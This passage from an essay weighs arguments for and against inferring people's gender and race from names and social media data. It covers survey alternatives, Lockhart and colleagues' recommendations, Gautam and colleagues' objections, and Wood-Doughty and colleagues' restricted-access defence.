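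The comparison reverses for Chinese authors. If half of them were women and they answered at the same rates, the survey would put the share of women at 57%. Genderize.io, which misclassifies 43% of women and 13% of men among Chinese scholars, would put it at 35%. A researcher could combine the two methods by surveying a small random sample, using enough reminders or payment to get a high response rate, and then correcting the predictor's totals with the answers.

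People's answers can also depend on who is asking. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* notes that someone may report a different race in an anonymous census than on a mortgage application. Limited categories cause problems for surveys as well as for predictors. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* gives the example of Hmong Americans, whose severe disadvantage is hidden when they are counted in a broad Asian American category.

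Asking people for their demographic attributes, like predicting them, creates a record that others could misuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argues that handling demographic data responsibly matters as much as how an organisation obtains it.

### The case for refusing to predict

Lockhart and colleagues make five recommendations for predicting demographics from names. The first is "critical refusal", meaning that sometimes nobody should build or use the tool. They point out that researchers rarely infer sexuality, disability or class from names, although the information might be useful. They doubt that inferring gender or race is usually any more justified.

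They next recommend using names only when the study is about how others classify people. One study compared how journals treated authors with East Asian and British-origin names. Editors and reviewers could react to the same names that the researchers used, so names were a suitable measure.

They also advise building a predictor for a specific population, with expert knowledge of it. In Indramayu, a region of Indonesia, whether parents give a child an Arabic, Javanese or Indonesian name strongly indicates how religious the family is, but the same method would fail in most other places. The fourth recommendation is to study only groups that the predictor identifies accurately, which means some questions can't be studied. The last is to publish only totals for whole populations and to check them against a survey of the people being studied. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using individual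 predictions in a regression, because the errors are related to race, disability and other characteristics.

Gautam and colleagues go further, calling it unacceptable to infer people's identities from names, on grounds of both validity and ethics. They object that error rates are unknown and that both ways of handling ambiguous names distort the results, because assigning the majority label creates systematic errors and dropping the names changes who is in the study. A name also cannot capture everything that "gender" or "race" might mean in a study, such as a person's identity, upbringing, self-presentation or treatment by others.

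The ethical argument Gautam and colleagues make is that the errors fall mainly on people who are already marginalised, and that researchers have no right to accept this on their behalf. Misgendering can damage a person's dignity and mental health, and published labels can last for years. One dataset of authors in language technology, which later studies reused, misgendered some scientists and listed others under names they had given up. Those scientists had to seek corrections themselves. Gautam and colleagues do accept studies of perception and studies of what language models associate with names.

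Accurate predictions can also cause harm. Equalising recall would make a minority easier to target. In the earlier example, adding neighbourhood data raised a tool's recall for Black voters from 17% to 63%. That increase would help a researcher measure discrimination, but it would also let an advertiser exclude almost four times as many Black people from a job advertisement. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* cites a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with sensitive attributes being used to decide what they saw. It also warns that governments can use demographic data to detain and deport people.

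### The case for restricted use

Wood-Doughty and colleagues defend prediction, arguing that public health researchers need it. A study of mental health on Twitter, for example, should consider racial disparities in healthcare. Without data on race, researchers cannot see whether a problem is worse for one group or compare their results with ordinary health surveys.

The team published its code but limited access to its datasets and trained models. Users need approval from an ethics board and must sign an agreement that allows only population-level analysis and forbids targeting individuals by race or ethnicity. The team also acknowledges that many Twitter users may not know that researchers study their posts. American ethics boards have generally exempted passive monitoring of public posts from full review, but the team argues that consent has to be informed and that researchers should study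 how well users understand the terms of service.

Someone could still use predictions to find and harass members of a minority. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that platform moderators could use the same tools against automated harassment. They also argue that harassment is already so common that open tools would do more good than harm in the hands of researchers and moderators. The second argument depends on the tools staying in those hands. Moderators may also find it easier to detect abusive messages directly than to predict who will receive them.

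### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of the dispute is about evidence. Gautam and colleagues would dismiss results that nobody has checked against self-reports from the population being studied. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their models on Twitter users who had reported their race, so they met this condition for similar American users at the time. A new survey could show whether the models still work on X, and whether the corrected totals are accurate enough for a health study.

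The two sides also disagree about whether other methods could replace prediction. Gautam and colleagues recommend interviews and case studies, which can reveal more about people's experiences and respect their autonomy. A defender of prediction could answer that interviews cannot measure how common a problem is among millions of users. Each method suits some questions, so the answer depends on the study.

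Access rules probably prevent less misuse now than they did in 2020. General language models can now guess race from a profile without a special dataset, so withholding one research model stops fewer people. This weakens the safeguards that Wood-Doughty and colleagues rely on. It also weakens one reason for refusing to build such models, but it doesn't answer the objection to classifying people without asking them.

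Better evidence would not settle that objection. Suppose a name-based study mislabels a third of Black users but, after correction, gets the share of Black users with depression exactly right, and nobody outside the team sees the labels. Lockhart and colleagues' fifth recommendation could allow this study. Wood-Doughty and colleagues would probably weigh its health benefits against the risks and approve it under their agreement. Gautam and colleagues would object that the users had no say in how the researchers classified them, and would ask who benefits from the study's claimed "social good".

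Researchers could avoid much of this conflict by recruiting volunteers who report their own race and allow the team to study their posts. However, most of the information lost would be about small groups. For example, the survey that Wood-Doughty and colleagues used for testing included about 130 Asian users, too few to compare the mental health of Chinese, Indian and Filipino Americans.
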